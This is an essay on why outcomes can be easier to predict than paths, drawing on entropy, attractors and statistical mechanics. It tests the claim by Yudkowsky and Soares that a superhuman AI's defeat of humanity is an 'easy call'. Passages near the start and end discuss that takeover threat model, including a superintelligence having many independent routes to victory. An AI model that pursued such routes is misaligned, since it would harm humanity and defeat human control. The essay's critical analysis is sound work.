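# When an outcome is easier to predict than the path to it

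## What it means to predict an outcome but not the path

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, divide forecasts into "hard calls" and "easy calls". The details and timing of events are usually hard calls, but the final outcome can be an easy one. They consider the result of building superhuman AI an easy call. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they believe humanity would lose, though nobody can say in advance what strategy the AI would use.

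Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two examples from outside AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares give in the introduction to their book. We can predict that a lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will be drawn, and that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt without being able to work out where each molecule will be ten minutes later. They write that much of physics is like this, and that "we know where almost all paths lead." Quirk thinks the book makes a solid case overall but has a quibble with the comparison, because it suggests that a forecast about AI can be as certain as a natural law. Whether it can be depends on what makes the ice cube predictable and how many other things share that feature.

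A trajectory, or path, is the full sequence of states or moves that a system passes through, such as every move of a chess game. An outcome is a summary of where the path ends, such as who won. A coarse description treats many detailed states as the same. Every outcome is stated in some coarse description, which the forecaster chooses.

How easy an outcome is to predict depends heavily on how we group the possibilities. A lottery that draws six numbers out of 49 has 13,983,816 possible draws, and a forecaster who tries to name the right one will almost surely fail. Predicting whether one particular ticket will win is much easier, because it loses in all but one of those draws. But if the lottery has sold 14 million tickets, each filled in at random, the chance that anybody wins is about 63%, so that outcome is hard to call even though the draw is the same. Yudkowsky and Soares write that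 good forecasting means finding aspects of the future that become easy calls "when viewed from the right angle", and the angle here is a coarse description of the outcome.

The outcome that is easy to predict may not be what the forecaster wanted to know. AI Impacts, a research group, makes this point about chaotic systems, in which tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until they make the forecast useless. No intelligence can predict the exact course of such a system far ahead, but a forecaster can often predict something else, such as the statistics of the motion or a quantity even further from the original question.

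### Three comparisons

The claim that an outcome is easier to predict than the path to it can mean at least three things. It can mean that a summary is easier to predict than the detailed path behind it, that a late state of the system is easier to predict than an intermediate one, or that whether something happens is easier to predict than when.

These are easy to confuse because a good example often covers more than one. In an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a ride to the airport in a friend's car. The passenger cannot predict the turns the friend will take, but can predict before getting in that the car will reach the airport. "At the airport" is a summary of the ride, much shorter than a list of turns. It is also a late state, and the passenger is surer of it than of where the car will be halfway. The ride has both properties, but many processes have only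 one.

The book itself switches between the comparisons. In a passage that *Book Review* quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares ask how long it will take AIs to gain all the advantages that machines could have over brains. They answer that they don't know, and add, "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints." The wording suggests a comparison between a late state and a middle one, but the question they were answering was about a date.

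The historical record supports the view that dates are hard to predict. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, gives the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first foresaw nuclear chain reactions. He wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years. The page also cites a 1903 *New York Times* article, published about two months before the Wright brothers flew, whose author guessed that a working flying machine might take between one and ten million years of effort. Between 2021 and 2023, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus moved their estimate for the first truly general AI from 2049 to 2037 and then to 2033.

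A forecast that something will happen eventually is safe partly because it isn't proved wrong if the event hasn't happened by a particular date. But anyone who has to act on the forecast will want a deadline, and adding one brings back much of the uncertainty about timing.

### Why the summary comes almost free

The comparison between a summary and its path has a mathematical answer, which uses the idea of entropy. Entropy, in the sense that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures how uncertain a forecaster is about a result before learning it. A result with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so that a rare result carries many bits and a certain one carries none. The entropy of X is the average surprise over everything X could turn out to be:

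H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has 0.88 bits, and a coin with two heads has zero.

Now let X be the path and f(X) any outcome that one can compute from it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the relation:

H(X) = H(X, f(X)) ≥ H(f(X))

The equality on the left holds because anyone who knows the path can work out the outcome, so listing the outcome next to the path adds no uncertainty. The inequality on the right holds because someone who knows only the outcome may still be unsure which path led there. The two sides are equal only if f is one-to-one, meaning each outcome has exactly one possible path. Otherwise, the outcome has strictly less entropy than the path.

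A sequence of coin tosses can be much harder to predict than the number of heads in it. Woess and Erde, in *Mathematical Foundations of Information Theory*, treat n fair tosses as a string of zeros and ones, with each string having probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the number of heads as a quantity computed from the string. For 1,000 tosses, the string has 1,000 bits of entropy, while the number of heads has about 6.

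An outcome is never more uncertain than its path, whatever the process, so this fact alone doesn't show whether the outcome can be predicted. Suppose we toss a fair coin 1,001 times and ask whether heads outnumbered tails. The path has 1,001 bits of entropy and the outcome has 1, so by this measure the outcome is a thousand times less uncertain, but a forecaster still has only a 50% chance of guessing it. The inequality also holds if we ask whether 1,000 tosses will give between 400 and 600 heads, but a forecaster who answers yes to that question has less than a one in a billion chance of being wrong.

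A forecaster wants to know whether the outcome's probability is near 0 or near 1, though even then the outcome isn't certain. The examples Quirk found by searching the book for the phrase "easy call" include one that failed. In 1972, anybody would have expected Vesna Vulović to die in the plane crash that she survived.

The inequality does not give the probabilities either. "Almost all paths" means paths that together have almost all the probability, which may differ from almost all paths by count. Counting works in the lottery because the machine makes every draw equally likely. When nobody knows how probable the different paths are, a forecaster can list a thousand ways for something to happen and a dozen ways for it not to, and still not know which outcome is more likely.

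### Late states and middle states

No such theorem makes late states easier to predict than intermediate ones. In ordinary forecasting, later states are usually harder to predict. The weather ten days from now is harder to predict than the weather three days from now, because errors accumulate. The running count of heads in a series of coin tosses also gets harder to predict. Its entropy is about 4.4 bits after 100 tosses and about 6 bits after 1,000, and it keeps growing with each further toss.

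A coarser description can make the late state easier to predict. The chance that the share of heads lies between 45% and 55% is about 73% after 100 tosses and 99.9% after 1,000. So even for a coin, whether the late state is easier to predict depends on which feature of it we want to predict.

The pattern can also reverse because the process stops. Some systems have end states, also called absorbing states, which they never leave. For example, a process might have two end states, A and B, and at each step a 6% chance of ending in A, a 4% chance of ending in B, and a 90% chance of continuing. The chance that it is still running after n steps is 0.9ⁿ. If it has ended, the chance that it ended in A is 60%, because the odds favour A by 6 to 4 at every step.

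| Steps | Still undecided | Ended in A | Ended in B | Uncertainty about the state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 6% | 4% | 0.57 bits |
| 5 | 59% | 25% | 16% | 1.37 bits |
| 10 | 35% | 39% | 26% | 1.57 bits |
| 20 | 12% | 53% | 35% | 1.39 bits |
| 50 | 0.5% | 59.7% | 39.8% | 1.01 bits |

The state is easier to predict late in the process than in the middle. Uncertainty about it rises at first, peaks around step 10, and then falls. After 5 steps, a forecaster has to allow for three possibilities, with about 1.4 bits of uncertainty among them. After 50 steps, the process has almost surely ended, and almost all the remaining uncertainty is about which of the two end states it reached.

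A forecaster can be sure that a process will settle, and more certain of its late state than of its middle one, yet have little idea whether it will settle in A or B. The odds between A and B are 60 to 40 after 50 steps and will still be 60 to 40 after a million, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 1 for a question with two answers.

In the same example, it is easier to predict whether the process will end than when. A complete history of one run consists of the step at which it ended and the end state it reached. It has 5.66 bits of entropy, of which 4.69 come from the timing and 0.97 from whether the end state is A or B. Whether the process ever ends has no entropy, since the chance that it goes on forever is zero. Whether it ends by a given deadline is uncertain, and the chance that it has ended by step 5 is only 41%.

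If the odds at each step change to 9.9% for A and 0.1% for B, the process settles at the same pace as before, so the "still undecided" column in the table stays the same. But A now wins 99% of the time, and the uncertainty about the winner drops to 0.08 bits. The winner became predictable because A has a large advantage at every step.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is an easy call that building superhuman AI would lead to a world without people. A reader could agree that it would lead to some lasting new state of the world and still want separate reasons to think that state would have no people in it. Quirk holds roughly this position, and accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would certainly decide to.

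### Candidate conditions

Several things could push the probability of an outcome close to 0 or 1. The ride to the airport suggests one: Yudkowsky's passenger doesn't need a map of the route, because the passenger knows where the friend is trying to go and that the friend can drive. Quirk draws another from the book's chapter on how humanity would lose. In his account, a superintelligence would have many separate routes to victory and would need only one to work, so showing that one scenario is implausible does little to weaken the forecast. The other candidates below come from thinking about contests in general and about systems that settle.

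- The skill gap, which is the stronger side's advantage over the weaker in the contest actually being played, is large, and forecasters have a way of knowing its size.
- The stronger side has many independent winning routes, so that closing one leaves the others open.
- Many decisive events, such as goals, points or battles, add up to the result, so that luck in any one of them counts for little.
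- The correlation between those events is weak, so that a single accident cannot tip them all the same way.
- The objective is clear, in the sense that forecasters know what each side is trying to achieve and what would count as achieving it.
- The rules stay fixed while the process runs, so that experience from earlier cases still applies.
- The system has a single basin of attraction, which means that it settles into the same end state from every plausible starting point.
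- The end state lasts, unlike the car's stop at the airport, after which the friend may drive anywhere.

No case needs to meet all eight conditions. An ice cube has no objective and no opponent, and a football match has no basin of attraction in any useful sense. The following cases from physics, climate, sport, markets and the history of technology help show which conditions a forecast can do without.

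## Systems that settle: basins of attraction

A marble released inside a bowl rolls back and forth until it comes to rest at the bottom. We can predict where it will stop without knowing where it started or how hard someone pushed it, because friction removes whatever energy it began with.

Sommerer, in *The End of Classical Determinism* (1995), writes the motion of such a marble as

x″ + γx′ + 2x = 0

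where x is the distance from the bottom, x′ the speed, x″ the acceleration and γ the strength of the friction. The size of the swings shrinks in proportion to e^(−γt/2). The gap between two marbles released at different points obeys the same equation, so it shrinks at the same rate. With γ = 0.632, a value Sommerer uses for a later example, a little over four swings reduce the gap to about 0.2% of its original size. Without friction the marble would swing forever and the gap would never close for good, so anyone who wanted its position at some late time would still need to know where it started and how fast it was moving.

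Mathematicians call the bottom of the bowl an attractor because a marble that starts nearby ends up there. The attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the marble ends up at the bottom, which in this bowl is every starting point.

### Embryos and open systems

Biologists found something similar in embryos. In lectures that the Gifford Archives reproduce, Hans Driesch describes how the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux killed one of the first two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle, and the surviving cell grew into half an embryo. In 1891 and 1892 Driesch shook the cells of sea urchin embryos apart and kept them alive. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, he found that a separated cell could develop into a whole embryo. Roux did not accept this. In 1910 Jesse Francis McClendon repeated Driesch's result with frogs, which suggested that Roux got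 half an embryo because he left the dead cell in place, not because he used a different species.

Driesch called this equifinality, the property of reaching the same end state from different starts and by different routes. It had limits even in his own experiments. The 1892 drawings in UNSW Embryology's *H. Driesch manipulating blastomeres of sea urchin eggs* include half-embryos that became complete individuals, but also partly split embryos that became conjoined twins.

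The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy took up the term and connected it with open systems, which exchange matter and energy with their surroundings. His paper on the organism as a physical system was published in German in 1940, according to Monoskop's *Ludwig von Bertalanffy*, and later became a chapter of his book. He thought the classical laws of thermodynamics might hold for closed systems but not necessarily for open ones such as living things, according to the introductory note to *General System Theory* (von Bertalanffy, 1968).

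A sealed water tank holds whatever amount somebody put in it, but an open one can settle at the same level regardless of how much it held at the start. If 10 litres flow in every minute while 5% of the contents leak out, the level settles at 200 litres, where the leak equals the inflow. After an hour, a tank that started empty holds 190 litres and one that started with 1,000 litres holds 240. The final level changes if the inflow or the leak rate changes. If the inflow rises to 12 litres a minute, for example, the tank settles at 240 litres.

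### Two resting points

Many systems have more than one place to settle. The simplest example is

x′ = x − x³

which gives the rate of change of x at each value of x. The rate is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Between 0 and 1 it is positive, so x rises towards 1, and above 1 it is negative, so x falls back to 1. The negative side is a mirror image. Every positive start therefore ends at 1 and every negative start ends at −1. A system placed exactly at 0 would stay there, but the slightest push would send it to one side or the other.

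We need only the sign of the starting value to predict the outcome. If we know only that x starts between 1 and 9, we can be sure that it will end at 1. If we know that it starts between −0.001 and 0.003, our measurement is two thousand times more precise, but we are less certain of the outcome. If every value in that range is equally likely, there is a 25% chance that x ends at −1. The outcome is predictable when the whole range of possible starts lies inside one basin.

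If starting points are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and we can measure each one to within ε, the outcome is uncertain only for those within ε of zero, which make up a fraction ε/2 of the total. An error of 0.1 leaves 5% of starting points uncertain, and an error of 0.01 leaves 0.5%.

### Fractal boundaries

This convenient proportion can fail. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) showed that systems with several attractors commonly require very accurate starting conditions before anyone can reliably predict the end state. They described the problem with a power law:

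f(ε) ~ ε^α

Here f(ε) is the fraction of starts whose end state is uncertain when the measurement error is ε. The uncertainty exponent, α, is the dimension of the space of starts minus the dimension of the boundary between the basins. A smooth boundary, such as a line on a plane, has one dimension fewer than the space around it, so α = 1. A fractal boundary on a plane has detail at every scale and a dimension between 1 and 2, so α is less than 1.

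In *Fractal structures in nonlinear dynamics*, Aguirre, Viana and Sanjuán (2009) explain how such a boundary can arise when a system repeatedly stretches a block of starting points and folds it back over itself. In their example, one round divides the block into seven strips. Two go to the left attractor, two go to the right one, and three land back inside the block. The next round divides each of those three into seven thinner strips. As this repeats, strips that go left and strips that go right come to alternate at every scale.

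In a simpler case, the starts lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the middle third leads to end state A. The middle thirds of the two remaining pieces lead to B, the middle thirds of the four pieces left after that lead to A, and the pattern continues forever. The points that never fall in any middle third form the boundary, which is a Cantor set. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ undecided pieces, each 3⁻ⁿ long, and together they cover (2/3)ⁿ of the line. A forecaster whose error is about 3⁻ⁿ can't see finer detail, so the outcome is uncertain for roughly (2/3)ⁿ of the starts. Measuring three times more precisely therefore reduces the uncertain fraction by only a third. The exponent relating this fraction to the error is 1 − ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.369. Shipley (2019) gives the same value in *Strong-field gravitational lensing by black holes*, and finds Cantor-like patterns in the paths of light near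 a pair of black holes, where a ray may fall into either hole or escape.

Lamb and Le (2025), in *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons*, simulated a more extreme case, with two identical model neurons that each fire regularly on their own. Once coupled, the pair settles into either a regular rhythm or chaotic firing, depending on the starting state. The exponent was 0.182. Making the error in the starting state 256 times smaller reduced the share of uncertain starts only from 84% to 37%. They calculate that cutting this share tenfold requires an error about 400,000 (10^5.6) times smaller, though the printed exponent gives a figure nearer 300,000.

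| System | Exponent α | Improvement in measurement that cuts doubt tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x′ = x − x³ | 1 | 10-fold |
| Shaken double bowl (Sommerer) | 0.85 | 15-fold |
| Cantor basins (Shipley) | 0.369 | about 500-fold |
| Coupled neurons (Lamb and Le) | 0.182 | 300,000- to 400,000-fold |

The double bowl in the table is a marble in a track with two dips, shaken back and forth by a periodic force. Its path is chaotic. Sommerer estimates that a forecaster who knows the start to eight decimal digits can predict the path for about 50 swings, and that 20 digits would extend this to only about 120. But the marble settles into one of the dips and stays there, still moving erratically. Large regions of starts lie entirely in one basin, so for most starts the dip is easy to predict even though the path isn't. Sommerer compares the boundary between the basins to the continental divide in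 North America. In the mountains of Montana it may be hard to tell which ocean a stream will reach, but in most places it is obvious.

McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) concluded that fractal boundaries should be common in typical systems. Whether these boundaries make the outcome hard to predict also depends on the sizes of the basins. Lamb and Le ran their neurons from 10,000 random starting states and found that about 82% ended in chaotic firing, so a forecaster who always predicted chaos would be right about that often without measuring anything.

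### Riddled basins and basin entropy

In some systems, better measurement hardly improves prediction. A basin is riddled if every point in it has points of another basin arbitrarily close by. Sommerer and Edward Ott found an example in 1993 by letting the marble in the shaken double bowl also move sideways. The system still has two attractors, but a marble that starts arbitrarily close to one may end up at the other. The exponent is around 0.01, and placing the marble 10 orders of magnitude more precisely would reduce the uncertainty about its destination by only 25%. *Periodic-orbit analysis and scaling laws of intermingled basins of attraction* (2009) reports similar behaviour in an ecological model.

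Riddled basins are less common than chaos because they usually require some symmetry in the system. Sommerer's track, for example, has the same shape on both sides of its centre line. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory have demonstrated riddled basins in a physical electronic circuit.

The exponent measures how fast doubt about the outcome shrinks as measurement improves, but not how much doubt there is. Daza, Wagemakers and colleagues (2016) proposed a measure of that in *Basin entropy*. They divide the space of starting points into boxes as wide as the measurement error, run the system from several points in each box, and record the proportion that reaches each attractor. They calculate the Shannon entropy of those proportions for each box and average it over all the boxes.

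If 95 boxes out of 100 lead to a single end state and the other five are evenly split between two, the basin entropy is 0.05 bits. It is zero when there is only one attractor and can reach 1 bit when there are two. At 1 bit, knowing the box predicts the end state no better than tossing a coin. *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy* (Daza, Wagemakers and Sanjuán, 2022) compared two systems with riddled basins, both with an exponent of zero. A pendulum driven by a periodic force had a basin entropy of almost exactly 1 bit. The other system had about 0.6 bits, because one end state was more common within the boxes. A forecaster could therefore do better than chance in the second system, but measuring more finely would not improve the forecast.

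### What "it will settle" requires

To settle, a system needs some way to lose the effects of its starting state. In the bowl, friction removes energy, a process called dissipation. In the tank, the mechanism is negative feedback, since a higher level makes the leak faster. Aguirre and colleagues note that systems which conserve energy have no attractors. Even with dissipation, settling may mean only that the system stays within some region, as the shaken marble does.

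For the outcome to be easier to predict, the system must also have few basins, or one that contains nearly all plausible starting points. Positive feedback makes this less likely, because it pushes a system away from the middle and can create several end states. In x′ = x − x³, for example, any small departure from zero grows.

Finally, shocks must be too small to push the system across a boundary. If a shock moves x from 1 to 0.1, x returns to 1. A slightly larger shock that moves it to −0.1 makes it settle at −1 instead. Small shocks can also add up. If random jolts act on x continually, and their combined push over one unit of time is typically about 0.4, then by a standard approximation x will cross to the other basin after about 100 units of time on average. If the jolts are half as strong, the average wait is about 1.2 million units. Whether the end state can be treated as permanent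 therefore depends on the strength of the jolts and the length of the forecast.

Noise can also leave the end state uncertain even when the start is measured perfectly, as it did for some starts in the model studied in *Final state sensitivity in noisy chaotic scattering* (2021). Reducing the noise helped little, because the number of uncertain starts shrank in proportion to the noise strength raised to the power 0.109. At that rate, noise ten times weaker would leave almost 80% of them uncertain.

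### Knowing that there is one basin

When we have the equations, we can sometimes prove that a system has a single basin without running it. For the marble in the simple bowl, the total energy is E = x′²/2 + x². Using the equation of motion, we get

dE/dt = −γx′²

This is never positive, so the energy can't rise. The energy stops falling only while the marble is still. The marble can stay still only at the bottom, because anywhere else the slope sets it moving again. So the marble ends up at the bottom wherever it starts.

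Even when a quantity can only fall, we have to show that the fall can end in only one place before we can conclude that there is only one basin. In the system x′ = x − x³, for example, x⁴/4 − x²/2 can only fall, but it has two lowest points, at −1 and 1. We can use it to prove that x will settle, but not where.

To find the attractors of more complicated systems, researchers usually run a computer model from many random starts and see where it goes. Aguirre and colleagues say this common method works for most systems, though some have a very large number of attractors. If 10,000 random starts all reach the same end state, we can be 95% confident that any other basins cover less than about 0.03% of the region we sampled. That estimate doesn't apply to starts outside the region, and it depends on the model being accurate. When Sommerer changed one number in the equations for the riddled system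 from 0.098 to 0.1, both attractors stopped being attractors. The marble's sideways motion could then die down for long periods before bursting out again, so someone watching during a quiet period could easily have thought it had settled.

Driesch had no equations for how a sea urchin develops, but he could start many embryos in different ways and compare the results. If a process happens only once and nobody can model it reliably, a forecaster has to argue from the mechanism. The forecaster must identify what pushes the system towards the end state and show that it would still do so from every state the system might plausibly reach.

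## Ice in hot water: predicting a bulk state from molecular disorder

If we drop a 20-gram ice cube at 0°C into 200 grams of water at 80°C, in a cup that lets no heat escape, all the water will end up at about 65°C. Melting a gram of ice takes 334 joules and warming a gram of water by one degree takes 4.18 joules. The heat that the hot water loses must equal the heat that the ice gains, so the final temperature T satisfies

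200 × 4.18 × (80 − T) = (20 × 334) + (20 × 4.18 × T)

which gives T = 65.5°C. The cup contains about 7 × 10²⁴ molecules, but the calculation needs only two masses, two starting temperatures and two properties of water.

Predicting each molecule's path would be hopeless. *The Structure of Opacity* gives physicist Michael Berry's estimate that, in a box of gas, the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would make the molecules' motion unpredictable after about fifty collisions. A molecule in ordinary air collides that many times in about a hundred-millionth of a second.

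Conservation of energy doesn't explain the result by itself, because energy would also be conserved if the ice got colder and the water got hotter. The equation assumes that everything in the cup ends up at the same temperature, and counting the possible molecular states explains why it does.

### Counting arrangements

A microstate is the exact state of every part of a system. In *Microscopic Origins of Macroscopic Behavior*, Lebowitz (2021) defines the microstate of a gas as the position and momentum of every particle. A macrostate is a much cruder description. For example, we might divide a box of gas into cells and record roughly how many particles and how much energy each cell contains. A huge number of microstates share the same macrostate.

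A simple macrostate of a gas is the number of molecules in the left half of its box. Four molecules can be arranged between the two halves in 16 ways, of which six put two molecules on each side and one puts all four on the left. With 100 molecules, only one arrangement in about 1.3 × 10³⁰ puts them all on the left.

Suppose each molecule is equally likely to be on either side, independently of the others. If we score 1 for a molecule on the left and 0 for one on the right, each score has a variance of 1/4. Variances of independent quantities add, so the number on the left has a variance of N/4 and a standard deviation of √N/2. Dividing by N gives the standard deviation of the share on the left, 1/(2√N).

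| Molecules | Standard deviation of the share on the left | Chance that the share is outside 49–51% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 percentage points | 76% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | about 5 × 10⁻⁸⁹ |
| 10²² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ points (a fraction of 5 × 10⁻¹²) | less than 1 in 10 to the power 10¹⁷ |

About 400 millilitres of air contain 10²² molecules.

Ludwig Boltzmann applied the same kind of counting to energy in an 1877 paper, which Sharp and Matschinsky translated into English in *Translation of Ludwig Boltzmann's Paper* (2015). He imagined energy in equal units and considered seven molecules sharing seven of them. There are 1,716 ways to do this, and only seven give all the energy to one molecule. The most common pattern, with 420 arrangements, has three molecules with no energy, two with one unit, one with two and one with three. Boltzmann compared this with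 the game of Lotto, where the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 are as likely as any other five. A gas tends to become uniform only because there are far more uniform distributions than nonuniform ones.

We can use his method on two touching blocks of 50 molecules each that share 100 units of energy. Only one arrangement in about 7 × 10¹⁸ gives all the energy to the first block, while about 70% of arrangements give each block between 43 and 57 units. For blocks as large as an ice cube, almost every arrangement splits the energy so that both have the same temperature.

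### Running an Ehrenfest urn

The counts show which macrostates are large, but not how a system reaches them. Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest invented a simple model of the process in the early 1900s. *Irreversibility and typicality* (Baldovin, Caprini and Vulpiani, 2019) describes it as N numbered particles in two boxes, A and B. At each step we pick a number at random and move the particle with that number to the other box.

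Anyone can run a small version with the digits of pi as the random numbers. We number ten molecules from 0 to 9 and start with all of them in box A. The first digit is 3, so molecule 3 moves to B. Then molecules 1 and 4 move to B, and the next digit is 1 again, so molecule 1 moves back. Over the first 20 moves, the number of molecules in A is

9, 8, 7, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6

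The count reaches 5 after seven moves because a fuller box is more likely to lose a molecule. When nine of the ten molecules are in A, for instance, the next move has a nine in ten chance of taking one out of A. From move 7 to move 30, the count fluctuates between 2 and 7.

If box A starts with D more particles than half the total, the average excess after t moves is

D × (1 − 2/N)^t

so it falls to about 37% of its starting value after N/2 moves. Individual runs scatter around this average, with a standard deviation that settles at √N/2. Baldovin and colleagues simulated runs that started with 90% of the particles in A. For 1,000 particles the eventual scatter is about 16 particles, or 1.6% of the total, and for a million it is 500, or 0.05%. They also proved that as N grows, the chance that a single run stays close to the average for the whole of the approach to equilibrium tends to 1.

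A thermometer in the cup follows a smooth curve, and someone who knew how fast heat flows through the water could predict its reading after one minute as well as after an hour, though not the paths of the molecules. On the ride to the airport, by contrast, the passenger couldn't predict where the car would be halfway.

A system can leave equilibrium, so equilibrium isn't strictly an end state. Ten molecules will all be back in A once every 1,024 moves on average. For N molecules, the average is 2^N moves. Shim (2025), in *A commented translation of Boltzmann's work, "Ueber die sogenannte H-Curve"*, calculates that 1,000 particles making one move per second would take about 3.4 × 10²⁹³ years to return there.

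### Why the bulk result is reproducible

Boltzmann's explanation for real matter was that almost all the microstates in a small macrostate evolve towards larger macrostates. His modern followers call this typicality, though according to *Boltzmann and Gibbs* he didn't use the word himself. In Lebowitz's version, the fraction of microstates that behave otherwise shrinks exponentially as the number of atoms grows. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) applies the same reasoning to melting ice cubes.

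The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink objects that states don't evolve into other states just because the others are more numerous. *Maxwell's demon and impossibility statements* (2022) quotes his conclusion that the counting argument also needs some assumption about how the system moves. This seems right, because the Ehrenfest urn reaches equilibrium through a rule that picks particles at random. A rule that never moved any particle would leave them all in A, however few arrangements look like that. Lebowitz believes the counting argument is the correct explanation but concedes that it is far from a mathematical theorem and doesn't show how long the process takes. For a dilute gas, Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that almost all starting microstates follow the expected course, though his proof covered only about a fifth of the average time between collisions.

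Exceptions must exist, because the laws of mechanics work equally well backwards. If we could reverse the velocity of every molecule in the cup after the ice had melted, the ice cube would form again. Just after the reversal, the water would still be at 65°C, the same temperature as an ordinary cup. In the 1898 paper that Shim translates, Boltzmann describes such starting states for a gas and says they require the positions and motions of all the molecules to be adjusted to each other.

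In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965), the physicist E. T. Jaynes starts from the fact that experiments on bulk matter give the same result each time. An experimenter can set a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, but cannot control the microstate, which differs in every repetition. Jaynes considers the set of all microstates the experiment might have started in. The laws of mechanics carry this set to a new one of the same size, since they never merge two microstates into one. If the experiment always ends in the same macrostate, that macrostate must be large enough to hold the entire set. A thousand microstates cannot all end up in a macrostate that has room for ten. A reproducible process in an isolated system can therefore never lead to a smaller macrostate, which is the second law of thermodynamics.

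In a later paper, *Macroscopic Prediction*, which *Naive Comments* quotes, Jaynes concluded that if a bulk result is reproducible, any microscopic details that differed between the repetitions cannot have mattered. People who had never heard of molecules could learn from melting ice many times that all they needed to know about each cube was its size and temperature.

### When the prediction fails

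We can calculate the cup's final temperature because its total energy is conserved. If heat leaks out, the water will end up at room temperature instead.

It also depends on having very many nearly independent parts. If 10²² molecules moved in clumps of 10²⁰, there would be only 100 independent clumps, and the standard deviation of the share on the left would again be 5 percentage points.

Near a critical point, the temperature and pressure at which a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable, the density rises and falls together across regions much larger than a molecule. A clear fluid turns cloudy when these regions become large enough to scatter light. Jaynes's argument assumes that relative fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of molecules. In standard theory, they shrink roughly as N^−0.17 at the critical point. For 10²² molecules, they are therefore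 about one part in several thousand instead of one part in 10¹¹. Magnets have critical points too. A tiny grain of iron becomes magnetic as it cools through 770°C, and physicists can predict how strongly but not in which of several directions.

Predicting the bulk state of glass fails for another reason. When a melt cools quickly, its molecules get stuck before they can arrange themselves into a crystal. Two pieces of glass with the same composition, temperature and pressure can have different densities because one cooled faster, so predicting their densities requires knowing how they cooled. A window can look unchanged for centuries without being in equilibrium. Jaynes says that experimenters treat a system as being in equilibrium if its bulk properties have stopped changing for long enough, and that they can learn only from experience how long is enough.

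Chemical reactions show both the strength of equilibrium predictions and this limit on them. Hydrogen and iodine react to form hydrogen iodide, which also breaks down into hydrogen and iodine. At around 450°C, the reaction settles when the square of the amount of hydrogen iodide is about 50 times the product of the other two amounts. One mole each of hydrogen and iodine will produce about 1.56 moles of hydrogen iodide, leaving 0.22 moles of each of the others. Starting with two moles of pure hydrogen iodide gives the same mixture. For decades, chemists could calculate this mixture while believing that hydrogen iodide formed when a hydrogen molecule collided with an iodine molecule. Experiments in the 1960s suggested that the iodine first splits into atoms, but the predicted mixture stayed the same. Equilibrium calculations also predict that a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen should turn almost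 entirely into water, but at room temperature it can sit for years without noticeably reacting unless something ignites it.

Finally, the prediction requires that nobody has selected the microstate. Jaynes's example is the spin echo, which Erwin Hahn discovered in 1950. A radio pulse lines up the magnetic nuclei in a sample so that they start rotating together. Their speeds differ slightly, so they soon fan out and the magnetic signal vanishes. A second pulse then reverses their order, putting the fastest nuclei behind the slowest. The fast ones catch up, the nuclei line up again, and the signal reappears. Someone who measured only the sample's magnetisation after it had faded would have no reason to expect this.

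### From molecules to contests

Yudkowsky and Soares use the ice cube to support a forecast about superhuman AI. Applied to contests, the comparison would be that the stronger side wins in most of the ways a contest could go, just as molecules are mixed in most of their possible arrangements.

We can't forecast who will win at chess just by counting the legal games, because those are the same whoever is playing. If a beginner replaces a champion as White, the number of possible games that White wins doesn't change, but the forecast does. We could give more weight to the games the two players are likely to play, but we would already have to know who is likely to win.

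Physicists have good reasons to give equal weight to equal volumes of microstates. The laws of motion preserve those volumes, and predictions that use this weighting have worked for more than a century, though Baldovin and colleagues report that some authors dispute its privileged status. There is no agreed weighting for the possible futures of AI. *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* contrasts AI with an asteroid, where routine observations of the orbit would push all reasonable forecasters towards a similar estimate. The essay argues that rival views of AI explain what we have seen so far about equally well, so the evidence doesn't favour one over another. A commenter replies that aliens who saw a Moon-sized meteor heading for their planet could predict the result without having seen such an impact, and that everyday facts about algorithms and economics bear on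 AI in the same way. The reply has some force, because the essay assumes more than it shows about how equally the rival views fit the evidence. But the aliens would be relying on physics they all accept, while people who disagree about AI also disagree about which mechanisms will matter.

The comparison can also support the opposite forecast. Josh's *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety* contrasts two views of AI's impact, one likening it to chaos theory, with small actions now deciding everything, and the other to statistical mechanics. Josh leans about 90% towards the statistical view, on which many AI systems develop gradually, sudden shocks average out, and things will most likely be fine if enough scientists work on safety. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same branch of physics to support their confidence that humanity would lose. Statistical mechanics cannot settle this disagreement, because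 neither side has a count showing which outcome is the large macrostate.

Contests also lack a conserved quantity that determines the result, as energy does in the cup. Armies can recruit and companies can grow, so the totals at the start don't determine the totals at the end. Most contests have few parts as well, and a single decision may affect everything that follows. Even having many parts may not be enough to make the outcome predictable. In the passage that *Naive Comments* quotes, Jaynes remarks that we feel we understand what motivates individual people, yet we are bewildered by the economy that millions of them make up.

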